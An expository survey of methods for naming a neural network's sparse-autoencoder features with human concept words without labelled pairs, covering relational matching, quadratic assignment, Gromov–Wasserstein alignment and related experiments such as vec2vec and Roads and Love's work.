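# Translating a model's internal features into human concept words without labelled pairs

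## Features, concept words and what counts as unsupervised

A neural network trained to predict text or recognise images computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for every image or token (word or piece of a word). Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, break activations down into features, which are learned components that are more or less active on each input. One feature may be active on Arabic writing and another on pictures of bridges, but the network has no word labels for them. People learn their concept words independently of the network. Translating features into concept words without labelled pairs means matching the two without a list of which feature goes with which word.

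A translation would have practical uses. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two uses for features that people can interpret: monitoring when a particular feature is active in a network, and changing the network's behaviour predictably by raising or lowering a feature's activity.

### Why features have no names

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, which supplies one number in the activation. Neurons are hard to name because many respond to unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

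A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes an activation x and rebuilds it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is one entry in a learned dictionary, and each entry is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation. Its coefficient f(x) measures how active that entry is on the current input, and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error together with a penalty on total activity, so only a few entries are active on any one input. The dictionary can be far larger than the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. In the same year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied a similar recipe to Pythia-70M, another small language model.

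This procedure uses no concept labels and outputs a numbered list of features. Bricken and colleagues named feature A/1/3450 an Arabic script feature after looking at the text on which it was active, then tested the name. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated at 0.74 with a score for Arabic script computed from the characters. The name fits well, but the feature does not cover the whole concept. In their examples, it was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script feature was active.

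Tests of this kind are laborious, and public dictionaries are now very large. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had lowered the priority of fundamental research on such tools. Better SAEs would not remove the need for naming, because even an ideal extraction would leave open which word belongs to which entry. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concept extraction as a statistical problem whose solution is unique at best up to simple changes such as a relabelling. It also notes that in practice different random seeds can yield very different dictionaries.

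### Vocabularies and translation maps

A concept vocabulary is the set of words or short phrases that can be used as labels, and its scope varies between papers. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses the 20,000 most common English words. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) defines a concept as something that one or two words can express, and takes its vocabulary from the most frequent terms in a large collection of image captions. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, is less restrictive. It distinguishes a feature, which is a component of the network, from a concept, which it expresses as a description in natural language.

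A translation map is a rule that assigns vocabulary entries to features. The simplest kind is one-to-one, with a different word for every feature and no word left over, but this is rarely possible with real feature dictionaries. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the token "the", each in different contexts. A map from these features to single words has to be many-to-one. It may also have to be partial, leaving some features without a word and some words without a feature.

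Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, encountered both complications with images. They trained an SAE on the image activations of CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in a common space so that a picture lies close to its caption. They then gave each dictionary entry the word closest to it in that space. Two entries got the same name, "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the two entries got different names. When they removed "bridge", the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge respectively.

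A closest-word rule always returns some word, however poor the fit. In a user study by Rao and colleagues, people judged the images that activated an entry to be less consistent the further the entry lay from its assigned word, and the researchers concluded that some entries correspond to no consistent human concept. They therefore dropped entries below a similarity threshold and merged entries with the same name before comparing the map with human-labelled attributes of scenes, which made the map partial and many-to-one by design. The overlap with the human labels was 18.3 on the Jaccard index (the number of cases two sets share, divided by the number in either), compared with 22.0 when CLIP was used to retrieve images for each attribute directly. The gap is modest given that the SAE had not been built for that dataset, but the overlap is still far too low to rely on the assigned words without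 checking them.

### Two senses of co-occurrence

Much of the work on naming features relies on co-occurrence, a term that covers two different kinds of count.

Features can co-occur inside a model, as words do in text. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, passed 50,000 documents through the language model Gemma-2-2b and counted two SAE features as co-occurring whenever both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped about 16,000 features using only these counts. Dividing the features into two groups separated those active on code and mathematics from those active on English prose. Dividing them into three also split the English features roughly into those active on short messages and dialogue and those active on long scientific papers. The researchers could not get these descriptions from the counts, so they had to look at the documents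 on which each group's features were active.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built a similar structure for a biology textbook. They counted which features were active in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter, and linked features whose Jaccard index was high. The graph placed material from the same chapter close together, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because chapter information had already helped select the graph's features. A separate automated step produced readable labels for the links from the sentences behind each one. Studies like these are still unusual. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) notes that most analyses describe a feature by its most activating tokens or its dictionary entry, and leave co-occurrence patterns largely unexamined.

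Such a pattern could in principle be used for translation. Let F(i, j) be how often features i and j are active together, and W(u, v) how often the words u and v appear together in ordinary text. Relational matching looks for an assignment π of words to features such that F(i, j) is close to W(π(i), π(j)) for all pairs. Neither table links a feature to a word, and the two tables can come from separate collections of text. Suppose features 12 and 40 are often active together but rarely with feature 7, while "nurse" and "hospital" often appear together but rarely with "carburettor". The matching then assigns "carburettor" to feature 7, although nobody has looked at an input on which feature 7 is active.

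In the other sense, a feature co-occurs with a concept when both are present on the same input. Counting these co-occurrences requires inputs for which we know both the feature's activity and whether the concept applies. This method fixes what a feature means by pointing to the cases in which it is active. The test of the Arabic script label worked this way, using each token's characters to determine whether the concept applied.

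An early automated version for images is Network Dissection, a 2017 method that Oikarinen and Weng describe in detail. It uses a purpose-built dataset called Broden, in which every pixel is labelled with concepts from a fixed set. For each neuron, the method marks the image regions where the neuron's activity is in the top 0.5% and compares them with the regions that people labelled with a given concept. The neuron counts as a detector for that concept if the overlap (as before, the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeds 0.04. Because this threshold is low, a neuron can pass as a detector even when much of its activity falls outside the labelled region.

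A researcher who runs a single corpus, such as a newspaper archive, through a model can record both which features are active together and which words appear in the text when a given feature is active. The second record links features to words, so any method that uses it counts as pointing, even if its result is a co-occurrence table.

### What a method may know in advance

Methods for naming features use three sources of information: relations among the features and among the concept words, examples shared by both, and a labeller that already knows human language. The labeller is the person, model or algorithm that proposes the word. Many methods combine these sources, and readers cannot tell from the word "unsupervised" which ones a method uses.

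Research on translation between human languages met the same problem earlier. Its methods learn a numerical representation of the words in each language separately, then look for a transformation that maps one onto the other. The first methods needed a bilingual dictionary, but later ones needed as few as 25 word pairs, and then none. In *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning*, Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues (2020) examined the supposedly unsupervised methods and found that they had relied on several hidden connections between the languages. Some methods used words with identical spelling, and others benefited from a shared alphabet. Artetxe and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading, the two languages should have no symbols in common, so methods can rely only on the assumption that words with the same meaning occur in similar contexts. This assumption weakens as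 the two bodies of text become less alike, and researchers have reported that some methods fail when the texts come from different domains.

Feature numbers and English words meet the strict condition automatically, since "A/1/3450" and "Arabic" have no spelling in common. This makes relational matching of features harder than most of the translation work that inspired it. Artetxe and colleagues see no practical reason to refuse parallel text where it exists, as it does for a great many languages. Their objection applies more strongly to features, because someone who can run a model can produce shared examples at will by feeding it any text and watching its features. Scarcity therefore cannot justify using relations alone. Artetxe and colleagues offer two other reasons, which are scientific interest in whether alignment is possible without any common signal and the value of a setting that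 isolates what structure contributes. For features, a match found from relations alone also has the advantage that it does not depend on a labeller's habits of description.

CLIP-Dissect, a method by Oikarinen and Weng, shows how much a labeller can contribute. They present it as needing no labelled data, which is right in one respect, since nobody provides pairs of neurons and names. The user supplies a vision network, unlabelled images and a list of words. CLIP first scores every image against every word. The method then records how active a given neuron is on each image and picks the word whose scores across the images best match that activity.

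The labels are often good. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one class, so its correct name is known. On a network trained to recognise places, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the neurons tested, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions matched 65.5% of them well on average.

CLIP-Dissect needs no feature-word pairs, but it depends on the image-text pairs used to train CLIP. CLIP's table of scores is a dictionary between images and words, learned from images paired with text that people had written. If CLIP were retrained on the same images with "bridge" and "tree" swapped in every caption, CLIP-Dissect would swap those two labels too, even though the network under study had not changed.

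The same distinction applies to labellers that write free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use "unsupervised" for a system whose two halves both start as copies of the language model under study and are first trained on summaries written by another language model, Claude. This prior knowledge of English is useful because it lets a labeller propose feature names that no annotator has thought of. But it also means that a label may sound right because the labeller knows English, rather than because the label describes the feature accurately.

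### What a correct translation needs

Whatever information it uses, a method can find the correct word for a feature, other than by luck, only if the vocabulary contains a counterpart and the evidence singles that counterpart out. Some of the entries that Rao and colleagues examined had no consistent human concept behind them, so any label for them is wrong. In the carburettor example, relations identify feature 7, but swapping "nurse" and "hospital" between features 12 and 40 does not worsen the fit. More computation cannot determine which assignment is right without more words or a shared example.

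The last condition is that the method finds the answer the evidence supports. Oikarinen and Weng compared four ways of measuring how well a word's scores match a neuron's activity, using the same neurons, images and vocabulary. Plain cosine similarity, a standard measure of the angle between two lists of numbers, did poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images on which the neuron was barely active. A measure that emphasizes highly activating images did best.

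## Matching features to words by co-occurrence alone

Most tests of relational matching come from outside interpretability. In one of them, *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked how two-year-olds come to know 200 to 300 words with so little explicit teaching. They proposed that each concept has a signature, the pattern of its relations to all other concepts. The signature should recur in different systems because the systems describe the same world. For example, foxes, rabbits and grass appear together in both pictures and conversation. Someone who had seen many unlabelled pictures and separately heard a lot of talk could in principle work out which word goes with which kind of thing by lining up the two patterns.

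### Signatures in text, images and sound

Roads and Love built three systems of concepts from co-occurrence counts. For text, they used existing word vectors derived from 840 billion tokens of web pages. For images, they counted which of 19,995 object classes appeared together in about 9 million annotated pictures. For sound, they counted which of 632 event classes appeared together in about 2 million ten-second clips. The GloVe algorithm turned each table of counts into one vector (a list of numbers) per concept. It chooses the vectors so that the dot product of two of them, plus a constant for each concept, is close to the logarithm of the pair's co-occurrence count. Concepts that co-occur with similar sets of other concepts therefore get similar vectors, even if they rarely appear together.

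Roads and Love next computed the similarity of every pair of concepts within each system. A proposed matching between two systems lines up their lists of similarities, and its score, which they call the alignment correlation, is the Spearman correlation between the two lists. Spearman correlation uses ranks, so the score is high when the closest pairs in one system correspond to the closest pairs in the other, even if the two systems measure similarity on different scales.

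They knew the correct matching because they kept only concepts with the same one-word name in both systems. This left 434 concepts for text and images, 332 for text and sound, and 71 for images and sound. They generated up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy, from entirely wrong to nearly right, and checked whether the more accurate ones scored higher. The rank correlation between accuracy and score was 0.99 for text and images, and 0.92 for each of the other two combinations. They did not search for the matching with the highest score.

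The correlation between accuracy and score was much weaker for small sets of concepts. For the text and image systems, it was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Roads and Love conclude that learning gets easier as the number of concepts grows, because each additional concept adds a relation to every signature. With only two concepts, both signatures consist of the same single similarity, so they can't be used to tell the concepts apart.

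A rough calculation supports their explanation. Ten concepts have 45 pairwise similarities and 3.6 million possible matchings, and identifying one matching takes about 22 yes-or-no answers. Three hundred concepts have 44,850 similarities and require about 2,000 answers. The number of similarities grows about a thousandfold, while the number of answers needed grows only about a hundredfold. Many of the similarities are redundant, so the real advantage is smaller than these figures suggest.

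The best-scoring matching can be wrong even when accuracy and score are highly correlated. Roads and Love call a wrong matching that scores higher than the correct one a misleading mapping. Their measure of alignment strength is 1 if no wrong matching is misleading and 0 if all of them are. For concepts from text and images, it averaged 0.50 for sets of 10 and 0.945 for sets of 59. Even in the sets of 59, about one in eighteen of the sampled wrong matchings scored higher than the correct one, although some of these may be nearly right.

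Confusing similar concepts lowers the score least. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the alignment correlation by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for a swap between groups, such as a pear and a violin. Relational matching is therefore better at placing a concept among similar ones than at finding its exact name.

More evidence helped most when the sets of concepts were small. Adding sound as a third system raised the alignment strength for 10 concepts from 0.50 to 0.61. In the smallest sets, the words that children learn earliest had an alignment strength of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for randomly chosen words.

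### A worked example

Four words and four features are enough to show how the matching works. Suppose a body of text gives these similarities between words: bread–butter 0.80, bread–knife 0.50, bread–road 0.10, butter–knife 0.60, butter–road 0.00 and knife–road 0.20. Suppose also that a model has four unnamed features, f1 to f4, whose similarities come from how often they are active together.

Feature f2 has low similarity to all the other features, as "road" does to the other words, so f2 matches "road". The closest pair of features is f3 and f4, and the closest pair of words is "bread" and "butter", so these pairs match, which leaves "knife" for f1. "Butter" is closer to "knife" than "bread" is, and further from "road". Feature f4 is likewise closer to f1 than f3 is, and further from f2, so f4 matches "butter" and f3 matches "bread".

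A computer reaches the same answer by adding up squared differences. The table compares this assignment with one in which "bread" and "butter" are swapped.

| Features | Similarity | Words as assigned | Squared difference | Words with bread and butter swapped | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f3–f4 | 0.78 | bread–butter, 0.80 | 0.0004 | butter–bread, 0.80 | 0.0004 |
| f1–f4 | 0.61 | knife–butter, 0.60 | 0.0001 | knife–bread, 0.50 | 0.0121 |
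| f1–f3 | 0.52 | knife–bread, 0.50 | 0.0004 | knife–butter, 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| f1–f2 | 0.19 | knife–road, 0.20 | 0.0001 | knife–road, 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| f2–f3 | 0.08 | road–bread, 0.10 | 0.0004 | road–butter, 0.00 | 0.0064 |
| f2–f4 | 0.02 | road–butter, 0.00 | 0.0004 | road–bread, 0.10 | 0.0064 |
| Sum | | | 0.0018 | | 0.0318 |

Of the 24 ways to assign four words to four features, the first in the table has the lowest sum, and the one that swaps "bread" and "butter" has the second lowest. Exchanging "knife" and "road" instead would raise the sum to 1.0618, over thirty times the sum after the bread–butter swap. Roads and Love's score ranks these assignments in the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 for the correct one and 0.89 after the bread–butter swap.

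The sums for the best two assignments are so close that a small quirk of the model could change their order. Suppose this model related knives slightly more to bread than to butter, so that the similarities of f1 to f3 and f4 were reversed, to 0.61 and 0.52. The correct assignment would then have a sum of 0.0198 and the swapped one 0.0138, so the method would choose the wrong labels, and no one could detect the error from the sums. Exact ties, like the earlier one between "nurse" and "hospital", are another problem.

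### The general problem

In the notation introduced earlier, with F and W now standing for similarities, the task for N features and N words is to find the one-to-one assignment π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ [F(i, j) − W(π(i), π(j))]²

where the sum runs over all i and j. It counts every pair twice, so the best total in the example becomes 0.0036, but the ranking of assignments stays the same.

Mathematicians know this as a quadratic assignment problem. It is easiest to understand beside a simpler problem, linear assignment. If we had a table showing how well each feature suits each word, we could look for the assignment with the best total fit, and standard algorithms would find it quickly. Relational matching has no such table, because nobody has compared a feature with a word directly. How well "bread" suits f3 depends on which words the other features get, so the cost attaches to pairs of decisions.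 To see this in the formula, let P(i, u) be 1 if feature i gets word u and 0 otherwise. The quantity to minimise is then

Σ [F(i, k) − W(u, v)]² P(i, u) P(k, v)

with the sum over all features i and k and all words u and v. The product of two entries of P makes the problem quadratic.

The bracket in the first formula expands to F² + W² − 2FW. A one-to-one assignment uses every pair of features and every pair of words once, so the totals of F² and W² are the same for every assignment. Minimising the squared differences is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the products F(i, j) × W(π(i), π(j)), which tends to be larger when strongly related words are assigned to strongly related features.

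The Gromov–Wasserstein distance extends this comparison to systems of different sizes. Houry, Genans and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Dual Method for Matching Problems*, use it as their main example. Each feature i has a fixed weight a(i) and each word u a fixed weight b(u), and both sets of weights have the same total. P(i, u) now gives the amount of weight that goes from feature i to word u, and it can be a fraction. With D for the distances among features and E for the distances among words, the problem is to minimise

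½ Σ [D(i, k) − E(u, v)]² P(i, u) P(k, v)

subject to two conditions: the amounts leaving each feature i add up to a(i), and the amounts arriving at each word u add up to b(u). A feature can divide its weight between "bread" and "butter", and several features can send theirs to the same word. An unbalanced version replaces the two conditions with penalties, which allows some features and words to stay largely unmatched. This flexibility suits the many-to-one and partial maps that real feature dictionaries call for, although it also gives the method more ways to fit the relations.

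### Why the search is hard

The number of one-to-one assignments is N!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. For ten words it is 3,628,800, which a computer can check one by one. For twenty it is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and for a hundred about 10¹⁵⁸. The quadratic assignment problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

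Most practical methods therefore improve an assignment in steps. A simple method starts with random labels and swaps two words whenever this lowers the total. It stops at a local optimum, where no single swap helps, even though moving five words at once might give a much better result. Houry and colleagues use a more refined step, but they prove only that their algorithm ends close to a point that satisfies a local condition for optimality.

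A local optimum can still be useful if the two systems are alike enough. Houry and colleagues repeated a 2018 experiment by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola on translating between languages without any word pairs. They took vectors for the 20,000 most frequent words in each language and minimised the Gromov–Wasserstein objective between English and each of four other languages. They report a precision of 80.7% from English to Spanish and 72.7% from English to German, with similar figures in the opposite directions. The computation took 90 seconds, while the original method took 2,220 seconds to reach about the same precision. A large vocabulary is therefore not a barrier in itself. But this was a favourable case, because both sides were word vectors for European languages.

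### Matching images to words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested relational matching between images and words on 32 vision models and 27 language models. For each class of object, such as "cat" or "airplane", they averaged a vision model's vectors for pictures of that class. They separately averaged a language model's vectors for several phrases naming it. They then computed the distances between classes in each model and looked for the one-to-one matching that minimised the sum of squared differences between the two sets of distances.

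Their smaller tests used CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two image collections with the same ten classes. With ten classes, they could find the best matching by checking every one. Random matching gets 10% of the classes right on average, and most combinations of models did better. The strongest vision models were from the DINOv2 family, which learned from images without labels. In the main comparison, the best of them reached 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10 with another. The training method affected accuracy more than the size of the model did.

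Results varied widely between combinations. The table gives the accuracy of the best-scoring matching for one large model from each of three families, paired with two language models.

| Vision model | CIFAR-10, all-mpnet-base-v2 | CIFAR-10, All-Roberta-large-v1 | CINIC-10, all-mpnet-base-v2 | CINIC-10, All-Roberta-large-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.5% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| DeiT | 28.5% | 59.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
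| DINOv2 | 69.5% | 100.0% | 79.0% | 100.0% |

These figures are averages over 20 runs, each using a random half of the images. The 69.5% for DINOv2 has a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, so the choice of images alone could change much of the matching.

For DeiT, the best-scoring matching got 10.0% of the classes right, which is no better than chance. An approximate method called LocalCKA found a matching with a slightly worse score that got 68.0% right. In four of the twelve combinations, another method found a more accurate matching than the best-scoring one. Without the correct answers, a user could not tell these combinations from the ones that worked.

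Schnaus and colleagues also compared search methods. The next table covers DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1 on CIFAR-10, one of the combinations in which the correct matching has the best score. LocalCKA replaces the quadratic problem with a linear one. Optimal transport and FAQ are local improvement methods, MPOpt comes from computer vision, and Gurobi is a commercial general-purpose optimiser. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

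| Search method | Classes matched correctly | Average cost | Runs that reached the best possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 6.5% | 1.81 | 0% |
| LocalCKA | 18.5% | 0.53 | 5% |
| Optimal transport | 33.5% | 1.31 | 0% |
| FAQ | 38.0% | 0.55 | 0% |
| MPOpt | 94.0% | 0.33 | 90% |
| Gurobi | 100.0% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Factorized Hahn–Grant | 100.0% | 0.32 | 100% |

The objective value of a matching predicts its accuracy poorly until it is very close to the minimum. LocalCKA reached a much lower objective value than optimal transport but matched fewer classes correctly. This agrees with the weak correlation that Roads and Love found for sets of ten concepts. With so few relations, many different matchings have similar scores, and a local method can't reliably choose among them.

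The factorized Hahn–Grant method can often prove that its answer is the best possible. It repeatedly solves linear assignment problems and uses their solutions to move value from the quadratic part of the objective into a constant. No assignment can have an objective value below this constant, so it is a lower bound. The method also records the assignment with the lowest objective value it has found, and stops if that value equals the bound. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so doubling the classes makes it take about 32 times as long.

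### Larger sets and the unsupervised classifier

For larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues matched sets of 10 to 100 classes from CIFAR-100 and a 100-class selection from ImageNet, both large collections of labelled photographs. Accuracy was high for the smaller sets but fell as the sets grew, and they found accurate matchings mainly below about 40 classes. When they compared search methods on CIFAR-100, their own method could prove that its matching was the best for up to 40 classes. At 100 classes, a large gap remained between the best matching it found and the lower bound.

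The two studies measured different things, so this decline need not contradict Roads and Love's claim that more concepts make the task easier. Roads and Love tested whether the score distinguishes better from worse matchings in a sample whose accuracy they had fixed in advance, whereas Schnaus and colleagues had to find a good matching among all the possibilities. Schnaus and colleagues' larger sets also contained finer distinctions between classes. They chose the best-aligned classes for each set size, so larger sets included classes that aligned less well. More concepts provide more evidence only if the added concepts have similar relations on both sides and the search method can handle the extra possibilities.

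Schnaus and colleagues also built an image classifier that needs no labelled images. They used k-means clustering to sort the CIFAR-10 images into ten groups according to their vectors. They then matched the centres of the groups to the ten class names and gave every image the name of its group. The best combination of models, DINOv2 with All-Roberta-large-v1, classified 51.1% of images correctly. The five other combinations they report ranged from 26.8% to 45.4%, and random naming would give 10%.

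Matching caused more of the errors than clustering did. For DeiT with All-Roberta-large-v1, the classifier labelled 45.4% of images correctly, compared with 84.6% when the researchers gave the same groups their correct names. The matching had named only about half of the groups correctly, and each wrong name mislabelled a whole group. The older search methods labelled between 3.7% and 20.6% of images correctly.

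### Where supervision enters

The matching step in these experiments uses no image-word pairs, but human labels shaped its inputs. In the main tests, Schnaus and colleagues used class labels to decide which images to average, so the images were already sorted into "cat", "dog" and so on, and only the group names were missing. The classifier doesn't use these labels, but it still relies on the assumption that the images fall into ten groups and that the vocabulary consists of exactly the ten right names.

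The larger tests depend more directly on the answers, because the researchers chose sets of classes whose distances agreed best when every class was already paired with its correct name. This is reasonable for finding out whether any large matchable sets exist, but it doesn't show how often relational matching would succeed on classes chosen without knowing the answers. The high accuracy on the smaller sets is best read as a favourable case.

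CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DeiT from images with class labels, so DINOv2 is the fairest test of matching without supervision. Its excellent results on ten classes are encouraging, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy fell more steeply than that of the other two models. CLIP did best on most of the larger sets, and the researchers suggest that training with language can bring the relations among images closer to those among words.

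Roads and Love relied on human categories too. The classes in their image and sound systems came from annotations by people or software, so each item to be matched was already a human concept. In another test, they used vectors that a network had learned from pixels alone and reported that alignment strength remained relatively high. They still used the known classes to pick one picture to represent each concept. They left searching for a matching to future work.

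Later work on joining image and text models often uses a few known pairs, which can replace a great deal of search. *SOTAlign* (2026) first fits a simple linear map to a limited number of image-text pairs, then uses the map to guide training on unpaired images and texts.

### A check with untrained networks

Matching by relations could succeed even if a network has learned nothing about concepts. Schnaus and colleagues provide some evidence on this in an appendix. They measured how well the nearest neighbours of an image corresponded to those of its caption, first with all the pairs correct and then with a growing share of them shuffled. Agreement fell steadily as the share grew, which they take as a sign that relations carry information about the correct matching.

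They repeated the test with vision networks whose weights were random, and with the raw pixels of the images. Agreement was lower overall but fell in the same steady way. Their explanation is that pictures of related things often share colours and backgrounds, such as the green landscapes behind animals. A random network roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so it represents similar pictures similarly.

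Part of the agreement is already present in the pixels, so the steady fall does not show that a trained network has organised its activations by concept. The higher agreement for trained networks does suggest that training adds something. The appendix does not report how many classes an untrained network would match correctly, which would be a useful control. If such a network scored well above chance, some of the success in the main tests would come from the images rather than from anything the models learned.

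### Has anyone matched language-model features to words?

Searches of arXiv found no study that assigns words to a language model's features using only the relations among the features and the relations among the words. An attempt may still exist in a blog post or an online forum. Several studies come close, but they match two sets of the same kind of item.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the most similar method. It matches SAE features from one model to those from another by solving a quadratic assignment problem with FAQ, one of the local methods in the comparison above. Its objective is equivalent to the sum of products F × W, with the second model's features in place of the words. The result shows which features correspond across models but does not name any of them.

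Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) also compare features with features in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. They run the same documents through two SAEs trained on the same part of a model, and treat two features as similar if they are active on the same tokens. This is a form of pointing because the documents are shared. The study excludes comparisons based on natural-language explanations.

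*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compares people with large language models on 93 colours. The items on both sides are therefore colours that already have names. The vec2vec method translates between the vector spaces of text-embedding models without paired texts.

A table of feature co-occurrences can already be built. In their graphs of features from a biology textbook, Winnicki and colleagues count a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation on any token exceeds a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. A table of word co-occurrences would have to use passages of the same size. Otherwise, some of the differences between the tables would come from passage size, since "nurse" and "hospital" may often share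 a chapter without sharing a sentence.

The harder problem is that real features don't correspond one-to-one with human concept words. In the image experiments, by contrast, every class had exactly one correct name in the vocabulary. Even if the unbalanced Gromov–Wasserstein method leaves some features without a word, they still influence the result, because each feature is part of every other feature's signature.

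A convincing trial would start with features whose meaning researchers have checked by other means, such as the Arabic script feature, and hide their names until the matching was done. The researchers would choose the features and the vocabulary without using the correct pairs. They would also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model, since patterns in the text itself could produce some correct matches.

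## Whether models and people organise concepts alike

Relational matching can name features correctly only if the relations among features resemble those among human concept words. Much of the evidence that they do comes from comparing models with one another. If networks trained separately on different data develop similar relations among the same items, one explanation is that those relations reflect the world, which people's words also describe.

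### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their activations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's view that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

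In one test, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through a vision model and the pictures' captions through a language model. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. If three of the ten pictures closest to a photograph of a harbour have captions that are also among the ten closest to the harbour's caption, that item scores 0.3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It was higher for more capable language models, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence.

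### Translating between models without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, conjecture a stronger version, in which networks with the same training objective and type of data become so alike that a translation between them can be learned without any known pairs. They tested this on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole passage. Two embedding models usually give the same sentence unrelated vectors, so a program built for one model's vectors can't use the other's.

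Their method, vec2vec, starts from two collections of embeddings, made by different models from different texts. An adapter A₁ converts the first model's embeddings to a common format, a shared network T processes them, and another adapter B₂ turns the result into vectors in the second model's format. The translation of an embedding x is

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

and two more adapters handle the opposite direction. Since there are no correct answers to train on, vec2vec relies on four indirect requirements:

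- Translated embeddings should look like genuine embeddings from the target model. A separate network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the two apart, and vec2vec learns to make this harder. Another pair of discriminators does the same for the common format.
- An embedding that goes into the common format and back to its own model should come out nearly unchanged.
- An embedding that goes to the other model and back should also return to its starting point. This is called cycle consistency.
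- The similarities between pairs of translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target model.

The last requirement uses the same information as relational matching. Without it, a translator could produce realistic vectors that belong to the wrong texts.

Jha and colleagues trained most of their translators on 1 million passages for each model, from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They used five main embedding models with 109 to 278 million parameters. To test a translation, they checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidate embeddings came from the same text. Between models with different base networks, it did for 82% to 100% of texts, although the two models had never processed the same passage during training. Removing cycle consistency or the requirement on pairwise similarities reduced accuracy for one such pair from 91% to about zero.

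Six of the twenty translations, those among GTE, E5 and Stella, are weaker evidence. All three models build on a network called BERT, and comparing their original vectors without translation already found the right text at least 99% of the time.

The method also had clear failures. On hospital records, very unlike the training text, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. It ranged from 0% to 35% for translations into CLIP's text embeddings, and from 0% to 72% in the opposite direction. Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but someone without paired texts would need another way to recognise a good run.

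### Simpler methods

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced most of this machinery with small-scale relational matching. The method sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and computes the similarities among the cluster centres. It then matches the two sets of centres by solving a quadratic assignment problem, the same problem as in matching features to words. Any one matching may contain mistakes, so the method repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and combines the results.

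The method then describes every embedding by its similarities to all the matched centres, finds embeddings in the other model with similar descriptions, and treats their average as its provisional partner. It uses these provisional pairs to calculate the rotation or reflection that best maps one space onto the other. It then applies this map, finds closer partners and recalculates the map, repeating these steps many times.

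The table shows how often each method found the right text for six of the twenty translations. Dar used a separate test set of the same size.

| Translation | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 (same base network) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GTE to GTR | 0% | 91% | 98% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 98% |
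| Stella to GTR | 0% | 100% | 96% |

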